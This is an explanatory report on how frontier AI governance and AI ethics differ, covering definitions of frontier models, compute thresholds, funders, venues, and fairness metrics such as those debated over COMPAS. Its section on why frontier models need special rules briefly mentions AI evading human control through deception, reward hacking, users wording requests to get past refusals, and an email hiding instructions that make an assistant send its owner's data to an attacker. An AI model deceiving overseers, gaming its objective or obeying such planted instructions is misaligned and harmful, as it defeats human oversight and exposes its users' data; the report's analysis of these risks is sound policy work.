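# Frontier AI governance and AI ethics: where the boundary lies and how the two fields divide their work

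## What are frontier AI governance and AI ethics?

Frontier AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and research that aim to control how companies develop and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field worry mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage. AI ethics, as this report uses the term, is a research and advocacy field concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems. It mostly studies systems that employers, hospitals, banks and police forces already use.

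Both fields aim to protect people from AI, but they developed largely separately. Their public disputes, such as the one over an open letter in March 2023, tend to be about which harms deserve attention first. *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" (the mainly technical field that tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable) as overlapping communities, and argues that the popular picture of two opposed camps is in many ways wrong.

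### Two cases

Suppose a retail chain buys software to screen job applicants. The vendor built it from the chain's past applications and its managers' hiring decisions, and it scores every new applicant. Recruiters read only the applications that score in the top fifth.

An AI ethics researcher would start with the people below the cut-off, and ask whether women, Black applicants or people with disabilities fall there more often than others with similar qualifications. The researcher would also ask whether the score predicts who does the job well or only reproduces the preferences of earlier managers. Other questions are whether rejected applicants ever learn that software scored them, and whether the vendor or the chain answers them if they object. A more basic question is whether anyone should hand such decisions to a data-driven system at all. FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability,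 and Transparency, the field's main academic meeting) listed that question among the research challenges for its 2026 edition.

In statistics, bias is any error that leans consistently one way. In AI ethics, the word usually means a consistent error that works against a group of people, such as women whose applications score lower because past managers mostly hired men. An audit is a methodical check of a system against a stated standard, ideally by someone who neither built it nor sells it. An auditor of the hiring tool might test for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores.

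A specialist in frontier AI governance would probably have little to say about the hiring tool, because it does one job and would not help anyone build a weapon, however unjust its decisions were. The specialist might ask whether the vendor had built it on a general-purpose model, but would then be interested in the company that developed the model rather than the retail chain. Developers' own policies follow the same pattern. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that most of the frameworks in which AI developers commit to act on dangerous capabilities contain no trigger for discriminatory harm, with NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions.

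Suppose that a developer has trained a new general-purpose model. It writes code better than its predecessor, and the developer's testers discover that it can also find security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. This case is plausible. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the past year had brought increasingly notable examples of AI in cyber-offence and cyber-defence.

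Here the frontier specialist asks how much more an attacker can do with the model than with tools already on the internet, and whether it helps beginners or only experts. The specialist also asks whether the safeguards hold when users try to get around them, and whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without safeguards. Other questions are who outside the company checks the answers to these questions, and whether that person can stop the release.

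An ethics researcher would ask different questions about the same model: who suffers when an attack succeeds (the customers of a bank with a large security team, or the claimants of a benefits office with none), who gets early access for defence, and what right a private company has to decide how much risk the public will run. Some would also distrust the warnings about the model because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, companies can profit from stories about powerful, hard-to-control AI whether or not the stories are true.

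A regulator could reasonably want answers to all of these questions, though it would need different staff to get them.

The cyber-capable model is a foundation model. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual definition: a model that developers train on broad data at scale and can adapt to many later tasks. One such model might draft letters, tutor a child and score job applicants, so both cases can arise in a single product.

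Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). One proposed definition of a frontier model sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without a break, would need about 116 days to reach it. Such a threshold appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate training computation before anyone knows what the model can do. However, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, training computation may not track the capabilities that cause concern.

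### Four kinds of work

Writers on this subject often conflate two distinctions. The first is between building, testing and repairing systems and making rules and deciding who enforces them. The second is between working on frontier models and working on AI systems in general, including simple scoring programs. The distinctions are independent, so together they give four kinds of work.

| | Frontier models | AI systems in general |
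|---|---|---|
| **Technical work** | AI safety: measure how well the model finds security flaws, and train it to refuse attackers | Fairness research: measure whether the hiring tool's scores disadvantage a group, and correct them |
| **Governance work** | Frontier AI governance: decide who tests the model before release and on what conditions the developer may release it | AI ethics policy: decide what the employer must disclose, who audits the tool and how an applicant can appeal |

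In the table, AI ethics is a broader category than frontier AI governance. It fills the whole right-hand column, which contains both fairness research and AI ethics policy. Frontier AI governance is a single cell, and its technical counterpart is called AI safety.

Most of the figures about a divide compare "safety" with "ethics" and treat governance inconsistently. Silva counted accepted papers at ten academic conferences, seven of them in machine learning or language processing, which do not publish reports written for ministries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected much of their safety literature from the websites of selected organisations, including GovAI, the think-tank RAND and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their "AI safety" category therefore contains a good deal of frontier AI governance, much more than Silva's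 does.

The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Many technical researchers work on the reliability of narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, and whether that counts as AI safety depends on how the term is defined. Silva put this work in a separate class, reserved "AI safety" for highly capable systems, and acknowledged that the definitions were a design choice.

A more serious problem is that much of AI ethics is neither engineering nor rule-making. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in safety and ethics to name their main area. Thirty-two chose technical work and 25 chose governance. Another 26 called their work sociotechnical, meaning that they study a system together with the people and institutions around it, and ten called it normative, meaning that they work on what ought to be done. That leaves 36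 of the 93 without an obvious row in the table, which suggests that the scheme is better for classifying tasks than researchers. The survey's participants came mainly through one conference, so the proportions may not hold for the two fields at large.

The term "AI governance" without "frontier" also causes confusion. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives definitions that range from broad to narrow. A broad one includes all the norms, laws and institutions that affect how AI development and deployment turn out for society, such as a city ordinance on hiring software or a rule about testing models for cyber-offence. A narrow one confines the field to helping humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI, which excludes the city ordinance. On the broad reading, which is more natural outside the specialist literature, AI governance covers the policy work of both fields.

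### Where the fields came from

Part of AI ethics comes from discrimination law, which dealt with unfair selection tests long before they were automated. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could break civil-rights law by using a test that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate and had not been shown to relate to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The same reasoning applies, with little adjustment, to a score from a computer program. A coalition of American civil-rights groups made this link in 2014, when it published principles for the era of "big data" that called for fairness in automated decisions.

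The academic side drew on other traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) names critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how institutions and power shape technology. Ethics researchers took from these traditions the habit of looking beyond the program itself. A safety researcher might conclude that the hiring tool's objective was badly specified, while an ethics researcher would look at the managers whose decisions became the training data and ask whose interests the objective served.

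AI ethics grew faster when researchers documented discrimination in products already in use, including face-analysis software, search engines and a health-care program that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its two main conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), began in 2018.

Frontier AI governance has a shorter history than AI ethics and has involved fewer people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that machines far more intelligent than humans could bring either enormous benefit or existential catastrophe, and that the gap between those outcomes justified preparing early. The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was more likely than Bostrom did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) restated some of these concerns as five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without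 doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, took up the cause and supplied many of the field's funders and recruits.

Silva, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics. A field's origins can help explain which harms its community tends to overlook, but they cannot establish whether a particular model helps attackers.

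Even if engineers solved the technical problems, the questions of who builds the systems, and under what pressure from rivals, would remain. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford, turned these questions into a research programme. In 2018 he founded GovAI, which succeeded earlier groups at Yale and Oxford, and published a research agenda that GovAI credits with helping to define the field. GovAI is assessing its own founder's work, but it is hard to name a rival document from the same years. Much of the programme came from security studies, including its concern with races between states, strategic instability and the difficulty of checking that another government keeps its promises.

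The word "frontier" came into use last. It spread among people working on policy in 2023, when the British government focused its AI Safety Summit on "frontier AI models". People were already worried about advanced AI, and the term named a category of models that legislators could try to define.

### Organisations, funders and venues

In early 2026 GovAI stated its mission as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". According to its website, its research centres on security threats from general-purpose AI, but it also supports work on inequality, unemployment, privacy and unaccountable corporate decisions. Its researchers worked in both areas in 2025. They studied how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep to their safety frameworks and how language models might raise the risk of an epidemic, and they estimated what share of the work in American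 firms such models could affect.

GovAI is small, though its research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year. Its influence comes partly from training. In 2025, 74 people went through its three-month fellowship, and alumni of its programmes have moved on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a similar purpose. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (January 2026) described it as helping governments and institutions secure public benefit from advanced AI while managing systemic risk.

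The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, is a good counterpart on the ethics side. It wants to turn AI away from what it sees as its present course of commercial surveillance, power concentrated in very few companies, and too little public accountability. It takes no money from corporate donors because it exists to examine technology companies. Yet its 2026 staff list includes a senior adviser on safety and security and a senior fellow for economic and national security, so it now uses some of the vocabulary of frontier AI governance.

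The two fields get their money from different places. The most prominent funder of AI safety and frontier AI governance is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety research and governance work as separate headings under one aim, to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and prepare society for major advances in AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also focuses primarily on catastrophic risk and makes smaller grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. GovAI grew on funding from Open Philanthropy, which had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

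Ethics and public-interest work relies more on general-purpose foundations. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, have pledged $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a scope that runs from the arts and education to labour, democracy and security, so only some of the money will fund work that FAccT authors would consider AI ethics.

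The two fields also publish differently. Ethics researchers have their own peer-reviewed conferences: FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, which covers equity and access in algorithms. EAAMO's 2026 meeting is dedicated to expanding opportunity for underserved communities, according to LMU Munich's *Call for Papers*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Safety researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences, but they often discuss their newest work in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. Think-tanks in frontier AI governance mostly issue reports. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI draws people from both sides, which is why Bo and colleagues recruited there.

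FAccT has moved some way towards safety. Its 2027 call for papers invites work on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", as well as familiar topics such as audits and algorithmic fairness. It excludes papers about "purely hypothetical concerns" and those that don't engage deeply with the social side of computing. A study of how the cyber-capable model changes the work of a hospital's security staff would presumably qualify, but a paper on what its successor might do in five years would be less likely to.

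## Which models and risks count as frontier?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Much of the field starts from this definition, which covers models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. FAccT's exclusion of purely hypothetical concerns therefore fits poorly with frontier AI governance. Of the white paper's 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two worked at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft, while most of the rest came from universities and research institutes.

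### The 2023 definition, clause by clause

The words "foundation model" restrict the definition to models with many uses, which excludes one that only composes music. Anderljung and colleagues suggested counting training data as broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large collection of web text would qualify, unlike a set of weather records. They acknowledged that these ideas may be too vague for a statute and suggested that a regulator could instead list the types of model or the behaviours it means to cover. They also set no numerical threshold for "highly capable".

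The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the authors proposed come before anyone can know what a model does. For example, a developer might experiment on small versions to predict the full model's abilities, then use the results to decide whether to train it. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities would take effect too late to cover that decision. In 2023 the authors thought that no deployed model yet posed severe risks of the kind they meant, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. A model could also leave the category with a "no severe risk" label if its developer released it while its risks were uncertain and perhaps 12 months of monitoring produced no clear evidence of severe risk.

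They gave four examples of dangerous capabilities:

- enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyber-attacks that cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

The last clause sets the threshold at severe risks to public safety, by which the paper means significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, caused by deliberate misuse or accident. A hiring tool that rejected every applicant with a disability would fall far short of that threshold.

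The phrase "misuse or accident" also narrows the subject. The 2023 paper supports it by citing a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, whose title lists structure alongside accidents and misuse. Structural risks arise when AI changes the conditions under which people and institutions act, causing harm even though nobody abuses a system and nothing malfunctions. For instance, if most large retailers bought similar software to screen job applicants, an applicant rejected by one might be rejected by all the others. Much of AI ethics is about this kind of harm, which the 2023 definition omits.

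### Why these models might need special rules

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems, which they called unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The white paper's examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, calling such jumps a "mirage" produced by the way people measure skills. If a sum takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will get the whole sum right about 11 per cent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 60 per cent. A chart of correct answers would show a leap, although the underlying ability improved gradually.

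The white paper replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a mathematical answer is either right or wrong, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would have predicted the result. This seems right for regulation, because a regulator needs a forecast and gains little from a smooth curve that researchers find afterwards.

A model's abilities also change after release. Users found that language models gave better answers when told to reason step by step. Customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) or connect it to a search engine. Tests at release therefore cannot show what a model will be able to do a year later, and one proposal is to repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months.

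The deployment problem is that safeguards are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant that reads it sends the attacker its owner's data. Better filters would only partly help, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. For example, a propagandist may want nearly the same persuasive text as a company writing its newsletter.

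In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities can also spread quickly. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then tried to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA for less than $600. These cases are good evidence that capabilities spread, but much weaker evidence that dangerous ones will, because they are not necessarily typical and some may be benign.

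The three problems are worse in combination. Rules for a particular sector assume that a regulator can find the users, as it can find the retail chain that bought the hiring tool. With a general-purpose model, a stranger may discover a dangerous use after the weights have spread, and criminals and hostile states do not obey the regulator. The paper concludes that rules must also apply to developers, beginning before they release a model.

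Two of these problems also arise with ordinary systems. The vendor of the hiring tool may not know that it marks down women, and the damage depends on what managers do with the scores. Anderljung and colleagues set frontier models apart because the harm could be so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient, and they wanted to regulate development only in such cases. A court cannot undo a pandemic, but it can order the retail chain to drop the hiring tool and compensate the applicants, if they ever learn that software scored them.

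### What the authors left out, and why

The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. The white paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving deliberately dangerous models to other rules. First, anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or at least foresees it, so that person is easier to hold liable than the developer of a general-purpose model with an unforeseen use. Second, existing law should already cover such models, and where it does not, they thought legislators should amend it urgently. However, a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a narrow but severe danger still counts as frontier.

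The liability argument works well for a person who sets out to build a poison-finder, but less well for the system in the example, which began as a tool for discovering medicines. Its original developer had no bad intent, and if a thief copied the model and reversed its goal, the regulator would face the same proliferation problem as with a frontier model. It is also a little odd that the paper cites this system as evidence that chemical-weapon capabilities were starting to emerge, since the paper's definition of a frontier model does not cover it.

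The other large omission is harm from present-day systems. The paper described frontier regulation as only one part of a broader policy portfolio. It said governments should urgently address the risks of current AI, and presented its proposals as a complement to that work. It added that parts of its safety standards could also suit current systems. It left open how the new rules would fit with other AI regulation, listing this among the practical details still to settle.

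### Three ways to draw the line

A regulator of frontier AI has to specify which models count as frontier. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes three methods. A regulator can set a compute threshold (such as 10^26 FLOP), compare a model with the best existing ones, or cover any model with a capability on a fixed list of dangerous capabilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method. It defines frontier systems as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, wording taken with little change from the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024.

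The table applies the three methods to the hiring tool, the toxic-molecule model, a developer's new flagship model and a two-year-old open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

| | More than 10^26 FLOP | Matches or exceeds the best general-purpose models | Has a listed dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring tool** | No | No | No |
| **Toxic-molecule model** | Almost certainly not | No, it has a single use | Yes, if the list applies to narrow models |
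| **New flagship model** | Probably | Yes | Unknown until someone tests it |
| **Two-year-old open-weight model** | Depends on its training run | Probably not, once better models exist | Yes, if it has the capability, whatever its age |

All three methods exclude the hiring tool, which is right given their purpose, because employment law covers the decision to reject an applicant. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued that policy should deal separately with the many kinds of system called "AI", because a recommended employment action and a deepfake video harm different people in different ways. On that view, the hiring tool needs its own rules, and classifying it as frontier would help little.

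The compute threshold is the easiest method to apply, because developers can check it in advance. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more, so a company that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply. Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as algorithms improve, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

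Fixed technical thresholds have worked poorly before. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, American export controls in the 1990s defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

An open-weight model can cross the threshold after its release. If its developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and someone who downloads it adds another 7 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but the original developer has already released the weights without having to meet any frontier rule. The white paper's possible remedy is to place minimal conditions on the open release of models that use a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would not help when fine-tuning adds a dangerous skill but barely changes the total. The threshold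 can also include too much, because a model that crosses it stays covered even if careful testing finds nothing dangerous.

Defining frontier models by comparison with existing ones always identifies a frontier, whether or not any model on it is dangerous. A model that counts as frontier at release because it is the best available may no longer count two years later, although it is just as capable and its users may have found new ways to get more out of it. A company that has just matched last year's best model is also excluded, even if its safeguards are worse than the leader's were. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not focus on those alone. This method also takes a lot of work, because the regulator has to measure the whole field again whenever someone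 releases a better model.

A fixed list of dangerous capabilities comes closest to what people are worried about. It covers the old open-weight model for as long as that model can help someone make a weapon, and it can cover the toxic-molecule model if legislators drop the requirement of breadth. But Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would have such capabilities, so a rule based on the list would apply only after somebody had built and tested the model. The list will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, regulators may lengthen it until it burdens harmless work, and a capability may stay on it after defenders have learned to cope with it.

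The white paper also describes a method that borrows from two of these. If regulators tested a model thoroughly and found no dangerous capability, they could exempt every model they expect to perform worse and examine only those they expect to perform better. As regulators learned more, fewer models would need examining. But it is hard to judge in advance which models will perform better. A smaller model with a new algorithm, or one trained on an unusually rich collection of biology papers, might be more dangerous than the larger model that passed.

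The white paper does not settle on a definition and describes none of the options as fully satisfying. Using two methods in sequence looks more promising than choosing one. A compute threshold is easy to apply, so it can determine which developers have to test their models, and the test results can determine what they must do next. The white paper comes close to this approach when it suggests a blanket exemption for models trained with less than roughly 10^26 FLOP, to spare academics and small companies.

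Such a sequence still does little about an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release an important public good in general, but thought developers might have to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that deployment was safe. They compared this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the company has fixed it.

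### A wider definition in 2026

Later usage differs from the 2023 definition in several ways. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialised domains, together with agents and robots that run on such models. An agent here is a system that plans and carries out tasks in several steps with little human help. A committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published the paper in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led it, and its many contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

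Because the definition includes "specialised domains", it covers systems that Anderljung and colleagues excluded. The toxic-molecule model would qualify if it was among the best of its kind. The definition sets no threshold for training computation or parameter count. Whether a system qualifies can also depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which is sensible for agents because a model that can only answer questions poses a different risk from the same model with access to a company's payment system. On this reading, the old open-weight model might count as frontier again if someone made it part of a capable agent.

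The list of risks is wider too. World Internet Conference names five areas: crime and other misuse; the integrity of information; critical systems; social cognition and structural risks; and catastrophic and existential risks. It says that the first three have already caused considerable harm, that social and structural effects are building up gradually in employment and education, and that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The list restores the structural risks that the 2023 definition omitted. Military uses are outside its scope.

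Under these terms, the hiring tool is still outside the frontier if it is a simple scoring program. If the vendor replaced it with an agent that runs on the newest flagship model, reads the applications, questions the applicants and arranges the interviews, that agent would be frontier AI by the 2026 definition. Its effect on who gets work could plausibly count as a structural risk. In that case, an AI ethics researcher and a frontier specialist would be studying the same system under the same heading.

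The wider definition is less precise. A company planning a training run could not tell from it whether the resulting model would count, and two regulators might disagree about which specialised models are at the frontier of their fields. The imprecision matters less here than it would in a statute, because the committee was surveying risks and assessing how well 24 countries had prepared for them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a category that could eventually support legal duties and perhaps licences, so they had a reason to keep it narrow.

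### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. Gina Helfrich (2024) argued in *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, that the term does harm and that people should reject it. In frontier AI governance, Schuett and colleagues and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* both cite her as a critic of the term but still use it.

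Some objections to the term "frontier" concern the metaphor. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) connects it with American land grabs and gold rushes, in which people used the idea of open territory to justify exploiting the resources and people they found there. The comparison extends easily to how developers gather writing and pictures to train their models, since most of that material belongs to other people.

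Another complaint is that the industry chose the term. Shortly before the British summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that the government had let AI companies set the agenda (recorded in Nerlich, 2023). He attributed the term to OpenAI and called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary". The affiliations on the white paper give some support to the point about industry, as do the organisations that have adopted the term. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, among them.

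The white paper, however, argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and warned that companies might capture the regulator or that licences might concentrate power in a few firms. Stilgoe's phrase "mostly imaginary" also seems less accurate now if the World Internet Conference is right about misuse and critical systems, although the conference's category is broader than the one Stilgoe was criticising.

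The best reply to the critics is that the category can be useful under another name. Some models may be dangerous in ways that a hiring tool is not, and people writing rules for those models need a term for them. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because European legislation already used it for a larger class. A separate term also does not oblige anyone to ignore other systems. The Centre for Future Generations, a think-tank, defended the British summit's focus but wrote that policymakers should not neglect the challenges of traditional AI. It then weakened its case by giving a self-driving car that endangers other road users as an example of frontier AI, because such a car is a specialised system and falls outside the 2023 definition.

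Elizabeth Seger and others prefer the term "highly-capable foundation models", which drops the frontier metaphor and doesn't suggest that a model stops being dangerous when a newer one arrives. Replacing "frontier" could also avoid a legal problem. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that courts in many countries interpret words in a statute by their ordinary meaning, whatever specialists intended. In ordinary English the frontier is the furthest point anyone has reached, so a court could exempt a two-year-old model that still helps people make weapons.

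## How does a fairness audit differ from a dangerous-capability evaluation?

The usual way to find out what a frontier model can do is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help someone else do it. AI ethics researchers more often use a fairness audit, which checks how a system's decisions or errors differ across groups of people. An auditor of the hiring tool can start from decisions about real applicants, while an evaluator of the cyber-capable model has to study attacks that may never happen.

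### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Three of the best known are demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. To define them for the hiring tool, let Y = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well and Y = 0 for one who would not. Let Ŷ = 1 if the score clears the cut-off, so that a recruiter reads the application, and Ŷ = 0 if it doesn't. G is the applicant's group, A or B, and P(X | Z) is the share of people fitting description Z who also fit X.

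- Demographic parity means that the tool passes the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equalised odds means that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Predictive parity means that a pass is equally good evidence in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

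Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defined all three, though she called the first "statistical parity" and the second "error rate balance".

Demographic parity is the easiest to check, because the auditor needs only the applicants' groups and the tool's verdicts. The other two also require Y, but the chain learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have done it well. The auditor has to estimate how many there were, perhaps by persuading the chain to interview a random sample of applicants from below the cut-off. The paired-application test avoids this problem, but it shows only whether the stated sex changes the score.

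### COMPAS and the conflict between metrics

The conflict between these metrics became widely known through COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what the defendants did later. They found that COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and low-risk about half as often among those who did. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for both races, since similar shares of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

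ProPublica was in effect testing for equalised odds and Northpointe for predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs. A large imbalance remained at a cut-off of 7, though some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low.

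She then proved that the two findings had to go together. The proof uses four quantities, which have the following meanings for the hiring tool:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those the tool passes who are qualified.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
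- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool passes.

In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the tool passes pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each qualified person it passes, it also passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people who get through, and dividing by the number of unqualified people in the group, (1 − p)N, gives the identity:

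FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the retail chain in a busy season, when recruiters read further down the list than the usual top fifth. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups.

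| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified applicants** | 500 | 200 |
| **Unqualified applicants** | 500 | 800 |
| **Qualified applicants who pass** | 400 | 160 |
| **Unqualified applicants who pass** | 100 | 40 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| **False-negative rate** | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| **False-positive rate** | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

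An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to reach a recruiter as an unqualified applicant from group B. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it passes 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other.

The vendor could try to fix this by adjusting the cut-offs. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 20 per cent, the tool would have to pass 160 unqualified applicants from that group. Keeping the PPV at 80 per cent would then require it to pass 640 qualified applicants as well, but group B has only 200. The vendor could instead lower group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent by passing only 25 of its unqualified applicants. At the same PPV, the tool could then pass only 100 of group A's 500 qualified applicants. It would reject 80 per cent of qualified applicants in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

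Giving up predictive parity allows equal error rates. If the tool failed 20 per cent of qualified people and passed 20 per cent of unqualified people in each group, it would pass 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group B. A pass would then be right half the time for group B and 80 per cent of the time for group A. Demographic parity creates a similar problem. If the tool passed 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, because the group has only 200 qualified people.

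These difficulties come from arithmetic, so better software can reduce but not remove them. The conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Even a tool that made no mistakes would fail demographic parity here, because it would pass half of group A and a fifth of group B.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate had been the same for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because Black defendants also had a lower false-negative rate, which raised their false-positive rate further.

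### Choosing a metric

The chain cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, so it has to decide whose complaint counts most. A qualified applicant cares about the false-negative rate because it is her chance of being unfairly rejected. The recruiters care about predictive parity because without it they would learn to trust a pass from group B less. Someone who thinks that group B has too few qualified applicants because of bad schools, or because earlier managers drove its members away, may reasonably prefer demographic parity. Chouldechova thought demographic parity suited employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but found it hard to justify for predicting crime. An auditor can calculate all of these measures but cannot determine from the calculations which one matters most.

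The base rates may be wrong. If "qualified" means "rated highly by a manager", and managers underrate people from group B, then the true share of qualified people in that group is above 20 per cent, and the audit's metrics would reflect the managers' prejudice. Arrest records raise a similar worry about COMPAS, because police don't catch everyone who reoffends and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

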